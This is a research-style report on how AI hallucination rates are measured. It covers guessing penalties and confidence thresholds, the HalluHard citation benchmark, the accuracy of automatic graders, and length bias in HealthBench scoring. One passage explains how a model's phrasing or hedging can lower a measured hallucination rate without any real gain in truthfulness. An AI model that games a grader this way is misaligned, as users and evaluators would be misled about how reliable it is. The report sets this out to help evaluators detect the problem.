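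| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 77 | 54 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 81 | 69 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 60 | 55 | 35 |

A training penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by only one per 100 questions, an improvement for almost any user. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers further, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems. This version has the lowest hallucination rate of the three, but it is the best choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than about seven right answers do good. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried a penalty of 20 with a smaller model on logic puzzles, and it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

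People reasonably want different confidence thresholds for different uses. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty for wrong answers of about 1 for homework help, so that a model needs 50% confidence to answer, and 100 for medical diagnosis, so that it needs 99%. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the product and the user. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold if the test states it. One model could then be best at every threshold, if it can adjust its behavior to the stated one.

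### Whether models follow a stated threshold

So far the evidence that models can abstain when the penalty makes guessing a bad bet is weak. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in arithmetic, medicine and science, and told them that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that gets 10% wrong and the rest right averages −9.1 points per question, far worse than if it had never answered.

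Later models may respond more to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a newer version of Kalai and colleagues' paper in which four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains. The newer version gives *t* points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is the same rule on a different scale.

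Moon's own experiments used smaller open models. The main group had 12 models, covering three stages of post-training in four model families. At a threshold of 75%, all of them scored worse than always abstaining. Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only their answer or "I abstain", and average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. The models did not seem to be following the scoring rule, because raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention, by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt mentioned no scoring rule.

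A sentence in the prompt about the format of the reply can change the number of false answers far more than the scoring rule does, so anyone reading a published hallucination rate has reason to ask for the exact prompt.

To follow a threshold, a model also needs some idea of how likely it is to be right, which may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Kalai and colleagues note that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can say so, while one that knows a little has to judge each answer. In an experiment from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 27B was wrong more often when its confidence was lower. Given no threshold, it tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%, the right cut-off for a test with a penalty of roughly 0.6. Its confidence was therefore a usable guide to its reliability, though its cut-off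 was fairly permissive.

Moon found that giving the model a confidence level did not solve the problem either. In one test, the prompt gave the model a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct, and the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.04.

Moon got better results by moving the decision outside the model. The model always answered, then judged whether its answer was correct, and a separate rule released the answer only if that judgment, after statistical correction, exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the rule released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% of the questions, with 82% accuracy. Per 100 questions, the outside rule gave roughly 33 right answers and 13 wrong ones, while the added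 line gave 6 right and 1 wrong. The added line produced far fewer hallucinations, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scores about 5 points and the outside rule nearly 20.

The outside rule had an advantage because Moon calibrated it with the correct answers to questions from the same test. When Moon calibrated the rule on one question set and applied it to a harder one, it did worse at a threshold of 75% than always abstaining.

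### Errors that are not guesses

Penalties for guessing help only if the model has some sign that it is guessing. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also make errors when they have the knowledge needed to answer. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. They used separate questions to check whether the model knew that fact.

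On 2,925 questions, eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had error rates ranging from 2.5% to 37%. Many errors remained even when the model had answered the separate questions correctly. For example, a model may pick Einstein over Fermi for a description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, because Einstein's name so often appears alongside the theory.

Another 500 questions were about everyday choices. In a similar question, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Gemini got 3.6% of the 500 questions wrong and DeepSeek 36.4%. Hu and colleagues designed the questions as traps, so these figures don't show how often models make such errors in ordinary use.

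Hu and colleagues also made models choose between two options, with no way to abstain, and did not vary the scoring. If a model is confident when it makes this kind of error, it will answer at any threshold, so changing the penalty will do little. Kalai and colleagues recognize that some errors come from a poor model rather than a missing fact. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts.

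### Replies and adoption

Some people who accept the diagnosis doubt that scoring is enough. IBM Think, the company's own publication, reported two objections from Kate Soule, who directs technical product management for IBM's Granite models. She said tests have to show where a model sits between always answering and always abstaining. She also expects hallucinations to persist under any scoring rule, and wants software on top of the model to check whether the source text supports each statement. Threshold scoring largely meets her first objection, since it penalizes needless abstention as well as guessing. It doesn't address the second, but it could be used alongside that kind of checking.

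Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told IBM Think that developers could also change pretraining so that it penalizes "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. He warned that this might make models worse in other ways, because researchers do not fully understand why the current method works so well.

The remedy also works better for short questions than for long replies. If a biography contains thirty correct facts and one invented date, Kalai and colleagues would count the whole reply as an error, though they concede that degrees of hallucination would be more natural. A model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question, and under a scheme with only three outcomes, graders must put each of these into one of the three.

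Adoption appears to have been limited. In November 2026 Moon still described the stated threshold as a proposal, and tested it by adding it to existing question sets. One of the ten surveyed benchmarks may have changed its main score since 2025. AA-Omniscience, the best-known test that penalizes wrong answers, is a separate hallucination test, and Kalai and colleagues argued that such tests would have little effect while the main leaderboards kept rewarding guesses.

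## Test questions compared with real use

Even a test that penalizes guessing can poorly predict how often a model hallucinates in real use if the test questions are unlike the ones users ask. Many factuality tests consist of single questions about well-documented subjects, with short answers, no web search and no request for sources. Users often hold long conversations, want detailed answers about obscure subjects, use products that can search the web, and sometimes need sources they can cite. Each difference can make a published hallucination rate higher or lower than the rate in real use.

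Measured hallucination rates can differ greatly between benchmarks. LongFact is a set of prompts that ask for long answers about concepts and objects, most of them well covered on the web. In a chart published with GPT-5, OpenAI gives hallucination rates for seven of its models with browsing switched off, and five of them had rates between 0.8% and 1.1% on LongFact's questions about concepts. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 71.8% for GPT-5 on its own benchmark, also without search.

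### How HalluHard works

HalluHard comes from researchers at EPFL in Lausanne and at institutes in Tübingen. It has 950 opening questions, which they call seed questions:

- The 250 legal questions come mostly from an existing set of verified questions. A model wrote 50 more in the style of past California bar exams, and a law student checked them.
- GPT-5-mini wrote the 250 research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers have between 5 and 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000.
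- GPT-5-mini also wrote the 250 medical questions, from clinical guidelines published before 2023.
- The 200 coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular protocol.

After the model under test answers a seed question, another model uses the conversation to generate a natural follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

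An automatic grader then picks out cited claims and looks up their sources, reading the full text where it can. It checks whether each source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. HalluHard thus tests groundedness, so a true claim with the wrong source counts against the model, but admitting uncertainty doesn't.

Coding replies seldom cite anything, so Fan and colleagues grade them differently. The grader looks for packages, functions or options that do not exist, and for imports that would fail. A reply with even one such mistake counts as a hallucination.

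To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 seed questions in each of the three fields with citations and checked up to five random claims per reply, or at most 1,500 claims per field. They used all 200 coding questions, which gave 600 replies. They argue that checking a fixed number of claims limits how much a model can gain by making fewer, less informative claims. Sampling stops long replies from outweighing short ones, but padding still lowers the hallucination rate because the random sample includes padding too.

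### The main rates

| Model | Average | Law (claims) | Medicine (claims) | Research (claims) | Coding (replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |

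Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same developer. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, had an average rate of 85.1%. All the models came out between August and December 2025, so these rates are out of date for anyone choosing a model now.

HalluHard's averages are hard to interpret because they combine the share of claims that failed in three fields with the share of responses that failed in coding. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Opus 4.5 with search gave incorrect information "in nearly a third of all cases". Outside coding, that figure is a share of claims, not of answers. Averaged over law, research and medicine, about 30.6% of Opus 4.5's cited claims failed. If failures were independent, a reply with five such claims would contain at least one failure 84% of the time. A failed claim may also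 be true but unsupported by its source. The Decoder contrasts the results with a remark by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that language models no longer hallucinate, and HalluHard is good evidence against that remark.

The average also hides each model's strengths. Without search, GPT-5.2 Thinking has a lower average rate of faulty replies than Opus 4.5, but with search Opus 4.5 has the lower rate. A buyer who relied on a test without search could therefore pick the weaker model for a product that searches. In coding with search, however, GPT-5.2 Thinking produced faulty replies about half as often as Opus 4.5.

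### Web search and sources

A test without search will usually overstate the error rate of a product that uses search, since search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's by more than a quarter. But search fixes some errors much better than others. On the research questions, Fan and colleagues report that with search, 7.0% of Opus 4.5's claims cited a source that the grader could not match to a real one, and 29.5% made a statement that the source did not support. These percentages overlap because a claim that cites a nonexistent source also counts as unsupported. Subtracting the 7.0% from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source but misreport its contents.

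| Research questions | Source missing or cited wrongly | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It halved Opus 4.5's rate of unsupported claims with real sources, but GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate stayed at about 46% to 47%. Fan and colleagues think the difference probably comes from what the models cite. GPT-5.2 more often retrieves research papers, many of them PDF files that the models could not open from a link, while Claude cites more encyclopedic pages. If so, part of Opus 4.5's advantage comes from choosing sources it can read, which may not help someone who needs the original paper.

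Readers can easily miss these errors because the link works and the title fits the subject. On these questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking with search would have an error rate of 6.4% if the test only checked whether cited sources exist, compared with 52.6% when the grader also reads them. A test that doesn't require sources, or doesn't check their contents, understates the error rate for people who rely on citations.

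Two rates in the main table were higher with search. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's in coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Neither increase is convincing, because chance alone could easily produce a gap of about five points with 600 coding replies per set-up, or about three and a half points with 1,500 legal claims. Errors cluster within conversations, so the true margins are wider. Nearly two-thirds of the coding increase came from the Elixir questions, where the rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%. These results show that search doesn't reliably help, but they are too weak to show that it does harm.

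Search has less room to reduce hallucination on familiar subjects. In OpenAI's chart of five models with browsing on, the lowest hallucination rate on LongFact's concept questions is 0.6%, compared with 0.8% in the companion chart without browsing. On FActScore, which asks for biographies, the lowest rate is 1.0% with browsing and 3.7% without.

### Long conversations and long answers

On the legal, research and medical questions, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, since each reply is based on the whole conversation so far. In the research conversations, about 4% of Opus 4.5's bad references from the first turn reappeared later (10 of 256), compared with about 20% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166).

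Repeated references can explain only part of the rise, since most bad references were not repeated. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. The model that wrote them for the legal conversations had instructions to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles, and narrow questions tend to need more obscure facts. A tester could separate the two causes by asking a model the same follow-up question in a new conversation and comparing the answers.

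In coding, the trend was the opposite. Conversations began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left the model less room to make things up. A single-turn test therefore probably understates errors in a long discussion of cases or papers, and may overstate them in a long coding session.

Answer length affects the rate because a question such as "in what year was this painting made?" requires one particular fact, whereas in a long answer the model can use facts it is more likely to get right. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 54% of the questions it attempted wrong. OpenAI's chart of seven models without browsing includes the same model, and no model's rate there exceeds 9.6% on either set of LongFact questions. A test of short, difficult questions can therefore make a model's ordinary prose look much less accurate than it is.

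Long answers give models more opportunities for error, and Fan and colleagues found that models abstain substantially less in open-ended replies than on short questions. A short-answer test can therefore overstate how readily a model will abstain when writing an essay.

Longer reasoning does not reliably solve the problem either. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Turning reasoning on lowered the rate a great deal, but adding more brought only a small and uneven gain. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every effort level. DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 76.8% over the four fields, slightly worse than the 75.8% of its non-reasoning version.

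More effort can also give users more unsupported claims even when the rate barely changes. When Opus 4.5 went from low to high effort on the legal questions, its replies included more citable claims, and the number the grader checked rose from 1,184 to 1,454. The share of checked claims that were unsupported fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%, but the number of unsupported claims in the sample rose from about 547 to 651.

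### Obscure subjects and invented ones

The coding results give a fairly clean comparison of common and rare subjects, because the grader and the type of task stay the same while the language changes. Python is far more widely used than Elixir or Scala, so a model's training data will contain much more of it. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its replies for Python, 62.0% for Elixir and 63.3% for Scala. The rates for Opus 4.5 varied less, at 20.0%, 23.3% and 29.3%. However, some questions ask for five libraries that do a certain job, and a less popular language may not have five, so a model can complete the list only by inventing some.

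In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions to see when the models abstain. In art and research, they used the same question templates for invented items and for real but obscure ones, such as a painting shown at a small gallery or a paper with six citations. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and give false answers about the real ones.

Their explanation is that an invented title does not appear in the training text, while an obscure one appears just often enough to make a guess seem worthwhile. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing. In a test like the one with the imaginary Hong Kong bookstore, a model may sensibly decline to describe a shop that never existed, yet still invent the opening year of a real shop mentioned only once online. Since users are more likely to ask about obscure things than imaginary ones, a test that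 uses only invented items will probably make a model look more cautious than it is in real use.

Reasoning had no consistent effect on abstention in this experiment. GPT-5.2 abstained much more with reasoning, especially on obscure items, whereas the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. The drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues saw may therefore depend on how a developer trains a model to reason.

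### Why GPT-5 models score 1% on one test and 72% on another

Web search cannot explain the gap between LongFact and HalluHard, because both figures were measured without it. Reasoning explains little of the gap, because GPT-5 with reasoning still had a hallucination rate of 64.8% on HalluHard. Coding replies do not explain it either, because GPT-5's average rate over the other three fields is even higher, at 78.9%.

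Obscurity accounts for some of the gap. In OpenAI's chart without browsing, rates range from 0.8% to 5.9% for concepts and from 3.7% to 37.7% for biographies, with no citations involved. But HalluHard's subjects are not all obscure. One sample research question asks how survival analysis, a standard branch of statistics, handles incomplete observations. A sample medical question asks about protein kinase inhibitors, a major class of cancer drugs. GPT-5 had rates above 90% in both fields, but it seems unlikely to have been wrong about nine-tenths of such material.

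The citation rule probably accounts for more. On LongFact, a claim passes if evidence anywhere on the web supports it, but on HalluHard the evidence has to be in the source the model cited. Suppose a model writes 100 claims about a familiar drug, 99 of them true, but for 60 of the true claims it cites a real paper that doesn't contain that detail. A tester who checks only whether the claims are true will correctly report a hallucination rate of 1%, and one who checks each claim against its citation will correctly report 61%.

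Search reduced Opus 4.5's rate on the medical questions from 85.6% to 29.2%, which supports this explanation. Search may have corrected some facts, but it also let the model find a source before citing it, instead of recalling one from memory.

### HalluHard as a forecast

HalluHard's rates would be a poor estimate of how often a general chatbot makes errors in real use. Fan and colleagues tried to write questions that would be hard even for models with search, in fields where mistakes are costly. Their average gives equal weight to law, research, medicine and coding, but few people's questions are divided that way. GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 38.2% on HalluHard with search, compared with the claim-level rate of 0.8% that Lyubimova took from OpenAI's system card.

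The grading rules are also stricter than most readers would be. A claim that its source only partly supports counts as a hallucination. So does a claim whose citation has a wrong year, volume or page number, even if the reader could find the source in seconds. In one case the grader rejected a reference to a physics article that a human annotator had accepted, because the reply gave the article's last page as 644 rather than 645.

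Most users never ask for citations after every factual statement, and asking for them may itself cause errors. A model without search has to recall authors, titles and page numbers, the kind of arbitrary detail that models get wrong. If not asked for citations, it might make the same claim and cite nothing.

Other features of the test can make the rate too low or harder to compare between models. The grader skips claims that have no citation, so a false statement without a source goes uncounted. The follow-up questions depend on the model's earlier replies, so two models get different questions after the first turn. A model that gives vague first answers might get easier follow-ups than one that goes into detail.

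For people who do need citations, such as lawyers and medical writers, HalluHard is closer to real use than LongFact is. The most relevant figures for them are in the column for their field and the row that matches their product's search setting. For a law firm choosing between the two models with search, those figures are 33.0% for Opus 4.5 and 35.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a difference small enough to be chance. With either model, about a third of the cited claims would need correcting or a better source.

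## How far automatic graders can be trusted

Language models produced the verdicts behind HalluHard's hallucination rates, and LongFact also relies on automatic grading. Two postgraduate students working for Fan and colleagues needed around ten hours to check the claims in ten replies by hand. An automatic grader is much faster, but its mistakes distort a hallucination rate most when hallucinations are rare.

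### Grading one claim at a time

LongFact came with a grader called SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which most later tests of long answers have also used. It has three steps:

1. A model splits the reply into claims that make sense on their own. From "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" it would extract one claim about her birthplace and one about her prizes.
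2. For each claim, the model writes a search query and gets back snippets, the few lines of text that Google shows with each result. It uses them to write another query, and repeats this for five rounds.
3. The model decides whether the snippets support the claim.

*SAGE* (2025), a paper on grading short answers, explains that FActScore, the test that asks for biographies, also splits replies into single facts but checks them against Wikipedia.

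SAFE works well for facts that encyclopedias state plainly. But it uses only search snippets and never opens the pages they come from, so it may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote that no snippet shows. It may also accept a false claim because a snippet is ambiguous. For example, it might accept the claim that a drug halved deaths because a snippet contains the words "halved deaths" but leaves out the rest of the sentence, which says this happened only in mice.

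HalluHard's grader can open web pages and PDF files. It searches until a model judges the evidence sufficient, for at most five rounds. It then picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, so it doesn't read whole papers. If it still can't decide, it passes the claim to a model with its own search tool.

In one case, a reply cited a review of leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, to support a claim about their effect on a rare decay. The snippets available to SAFE contained only a general description of the review, and SAFE rejected the claim. HalluHard's grader found the relevant discussion in the review and accepted the claim, as the human annotators had.

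### Agreement with human labels

Fan and colleagues tested three automatic graders on the ten replies the students had checked. The replies answered research questions and contained just over 120 claims in total. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the students' consensus, and how often the students agreed with each other.

| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
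|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's grader with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI's web-search grader with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The graders are good at checking whether a source exists but worse at checking whether it supports a claim, and unsupported claims are the more common failure on HalluHard. The ranking in the last column is based on very few claims. The percentages are consistent with the students agreeing about support on 99 of 107 claims, and the three graders matching them on 87, 84 and 81 of those 99. If that is how Fan and colleagues counted, only three claims separate HalluHard's grader from OpenAI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would also have tested the graders only on claims clear enough for both students to agree on, so the graders' agreement with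 the students over all the claims would probably be lower.

In a second check, of 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with HalluHard's grader on 94% of its verdicts about whether the source existed and 86% of its verdicts about whether it supported the claim. The annotator reviewed the grader's decisions rather than starting afresh, which may have made agreement more likely.

Many of the disagreements were about how strict to be. One reply cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck as advising teachers to guide struggling students with questions such as "Can you draw a diagram?" HalluHard's grader rejected the claim because the book doesn't contain those questions, while OpenAI's grader and the students accepted it as a fair paraphrase. HalluHard's grader was too lenient about a trademark case, accepting a general rule about puns that went beyond what the court had written. The two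 students also disagreed with each other mainly over strictness, so part of the gap between graders and people comes from an unclear standard, which a better grader would not fix.

### What grader errors do to a low rate

A grader's agreement rate is not enough to tell how far, or in which direction, its measured hallucination rate is from the true one. Suppose 50 of 100 claims are false. A grader that misses 12 of the false claims and makes no other mistake agrees with the correct labels 88% of the time and gives a hallucination rate of 38%. A grader that catches every false claim but also flags 12 true ones has the same agreement rate but gives a hallucination rate of 62%.

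Two separate figures are therefore necessary. A grader's sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of true claims that it passes. If *π* is the true share of false claims, the measured rate is

measured rate = sensitivity × *π* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *π*)

The table applies this to a grader with 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

| True rate | False claims flagged, per 1,000 claims | True claims wrongly flagged, per 1,000 claims | Measured rate |
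|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 510 | 12 | 52.2% |
| 30% | 255 | 21 | 27.6% |
| 1% | 8.5 | 29.7 | 3.8% |
| 0.5% | 4.25 | 29.85 | 3.4% |

If a developer halves a model's true hallucination rate from 1% to 0.5%, the measured rate falls by only 11%. Nearly all the model's claims are true, so most of the grader's flags are false alarms, and the number of false alarms hardly changes when the model improves. With the same grader, halving the true rate from 60% to 30% lowers the measured rate by 47%, close to the true fall of 50%. A hard test such as HalluHard can therefore show progress more clearly than an easy one.

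*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the grader in the table, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is 16.7%.

A very low measured rate can tell us something about a grader's specificity, but not its sensitivity. According to Lyubimova, the grader that OpenAI used for GPT-5.2 Thinking flagged 0.8% of the model's claims. It therefore cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 0.8% of the true ones, so its specificity on those replies was at least about 99%. But if it made no false alarms and caught only half the false claims, 1.6% of the claims would actually be false.

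### Correcting the measured rate

If sensitivity and specificity are known, it is possible to work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for automatic graders by solving the measured-rate equation for the true rate. For a measured rate of 3.82%, the estimated true rate is (0.0382 − 0.03) / 0.82, or 1%.

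To use the formula, testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample of claims that the grader has also judged. At low rates, small errors in these estimates change the result a lot. If the measured rate is 3.82% and specificity is 97.5% instead of 97%, the true rate is 1.6%. If specificity is 96.5%, the true rate is 0.4%. Estimating specificity to within half a point would take about 4,500 true claims, or several hundred hours of labeling at the students' pace.

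Published samples are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs labeled by people, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% (61 of 70) and a specificity of 96.8% (91 of 94), close to the grader in the table. But with only 94 pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be from about 91% to 99%. For a weaker grader, Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labeled examples would reduce the margin of error to about five points either way. That is enough to distinguish 30% from 60%, but not 1% from 0.5%.

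The formula can also give impossible answers. If the measured rate is 2% and the estimated false-alarm rate is 3%, it gives a true rate of −1.2%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out this limitation for medical tests. A measured rate of zero is also hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the grader reported no errors. With no false alarms, the formula gives zero whether the grader catches nearly every error or hardly any. Only human labels can show which, and in that study the grader caught roughly a fifth of the error patterns.

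The most serious limit is that the formula assumes the grader is equally accurate on every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The formula put it 33 points behind when it used the same sensitivity and specificity figures for both models. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the formula magnified the resulting error.

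A method that used human labels for each model separately correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends that testers publish the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when these figures are poor or differ between models.

### How phrasing can lower a measured rate

If a grader's accuracy varies between models, a new model can have a lower measured rate of false claims than an old one without being any more truthful. Suppose 5% of the claims are false for both models. The grader catches 85% of the old model's false claims and wrongly flags 3% of its true ones, so the measured rate is 7.1%. The new model phrases its claims in a way that the grader flags less often. The grader catches only 60% of the false ones and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones, so the measured rate is 4.0%, an apparent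 fall of 44%. Correcting both rates with the grader's error rates on the old model makes the apparent fall larger, from 5% to 1.2%, or 77%.

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five leading factuality metrics on 11 datasets and found them biased against replies that heavily paraphrased a source or drew on distant parts of it. A model that copies a source's wording should therefore get fewer false alarms than an equally accurate model that paraphrases.

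Hedging can remove a claim from the count. For legal replies, Fan and colleagues instruct the model that extracts claims to skip hedged statements. If a reply says that a court "may have" held something it never held, the extractor may leave the claim out, though a reader could still be misled. The researchers also instruct the grader not to count a claim as a hallucination if technical problems keep the grader from opening the source. A model that cites more pages behind access barriers could therefore score better than one that cites open pages.

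None of these studies shows that a developer's published improvement came about this way. But it could happen unintentionally if a developer picks the model version with the lowest measured hallucination rate. The best check is to have people label a fresh sample of each model's claims, including some that the grader passed, because reviewing only flagged claims cannot reveal what the grader missed.

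### When the test of a grader is flawed

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines six sets of metrics on four datasets, with 37 language models. The metrics range from word overlap with a source to grading by GPT-4. The paper compares several of them with human labels on two of the datasets.

GPT-4 was the most reliable grader on average, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores between 0.50 and 0.56. A classifier trained on dialogue averaged 0.67, but it scored 0.83 on one set of conversations and 0.49, worse than guessing, on another. The metrics also correlated weakly with one another, so the choice of metric could change which model looked better.

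The "mirage" arises when nearly all the replies in a dataset are hallucinations. On two sets of conversations, two of the metrics labeled every reply a hallucination. Their correct verdicts overlapped by more than 80%, and also largely matched those of the better metrics, though neither metric had distinguished good replies from bad ones. The study's GPT-4 grader is now several generations old, and none of the metrics searched the web, so the scores are weak evidence about current graders. It is still easy to make the mistake of testing a grader on a lopsided sample, including one where most claims are true. When only 1% of claims are false, a grader that passes everything is right 99% of the time.

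The prompts in HaluEval also contain both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. A method for detecting hallucinations can therefore score well by picking up differences in wording between the answers, without detecting whether the model is making things up. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods, which mostly use a model's internal calculations rather than looking up facts, on six datasets and 12 open models. Four of the datasets, including HaluEval, had this problem.

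Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that compares only the words in the two answers. They measured each method by the probability that it ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The baseline scored 0.98 on HaluEval. Their own method, DRIFT, scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

The remaining two datasets use replies that models wrote freely. Human experts labeled the replies in RAGTruth, and almost every method performed close to chance on them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, although their results also list one at 0.39 and one at 0.78. On HaluBench, DRIFT and an older method called SAPLMA both reached 0.91. Those scores are less impressive than they look because another automatic grader produced the labels and the word-comparison baseline scored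 0.77. A company that advertises a hallucination detector with near-perfect accuracy should be able to show that it tested the detector on freely written replies with human labels.

### Longer answers and higher scores

Some tests grade a reply against a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers about health, works this way. A longer reply has more chances to meet the criteria, so a model can raise its score by writing more, even if the extra text does little to help the reader.

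OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) acknowledges the problem and reports scores adjusted for length. OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of wordiness to estimate how much each extra character raises the score. Replies longer than 2,000 characters lose points in proportion to the excess, and shorter ones gain points. The penalty for each extra 500 characters is 2.99 points out of 100 on HealthBench, 3.92 on the harder HealthBench Hard, and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions.

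| Model | Mean length in characters | Raw HealthBench score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2,145 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |

Adjusting for reply length changes which model ranks first. It also cuts GPT-5.5 Instant's gain over GPT-5.3 Instant from 3.0 points to 1.8, so about 40% of the raw gain came from longer replies.

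The effect is much larger for models that write at length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares KMed-31B, a medical model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard. KMed-31B's replies averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. After adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25 and GPT-5.6 Sol 41. Undoing the adjustment gives raw scores of roughly 42 and 39, which would put the medical model slightly ahead.

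Developers have begun adapting to the length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose builders told it to cut padding but keep details such as drug doses and warning signs. Its average reply on HealthBench Professional fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which reduces the penalty by about 4.7 points. Clinicians would probably welcome the change, since the instructions protect the details they need. The builders also found that replies under 2,000 characters did worst, because they left out content that the rubric rewards.

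OpenAI estimated the length adjustment from its own models, and the relationship between length and score may be different for others. Taken literally, the formula would also add 15.7 points to a blank reply on HealthBench Hard, not far below GPT-5.3 Instant's adjusted score of 20.2. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a similar adjustment for open-ended answers but gives zero to any reply with a safety-critical error, whatever its length.

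## How a factuality test loses value once developers aim at it

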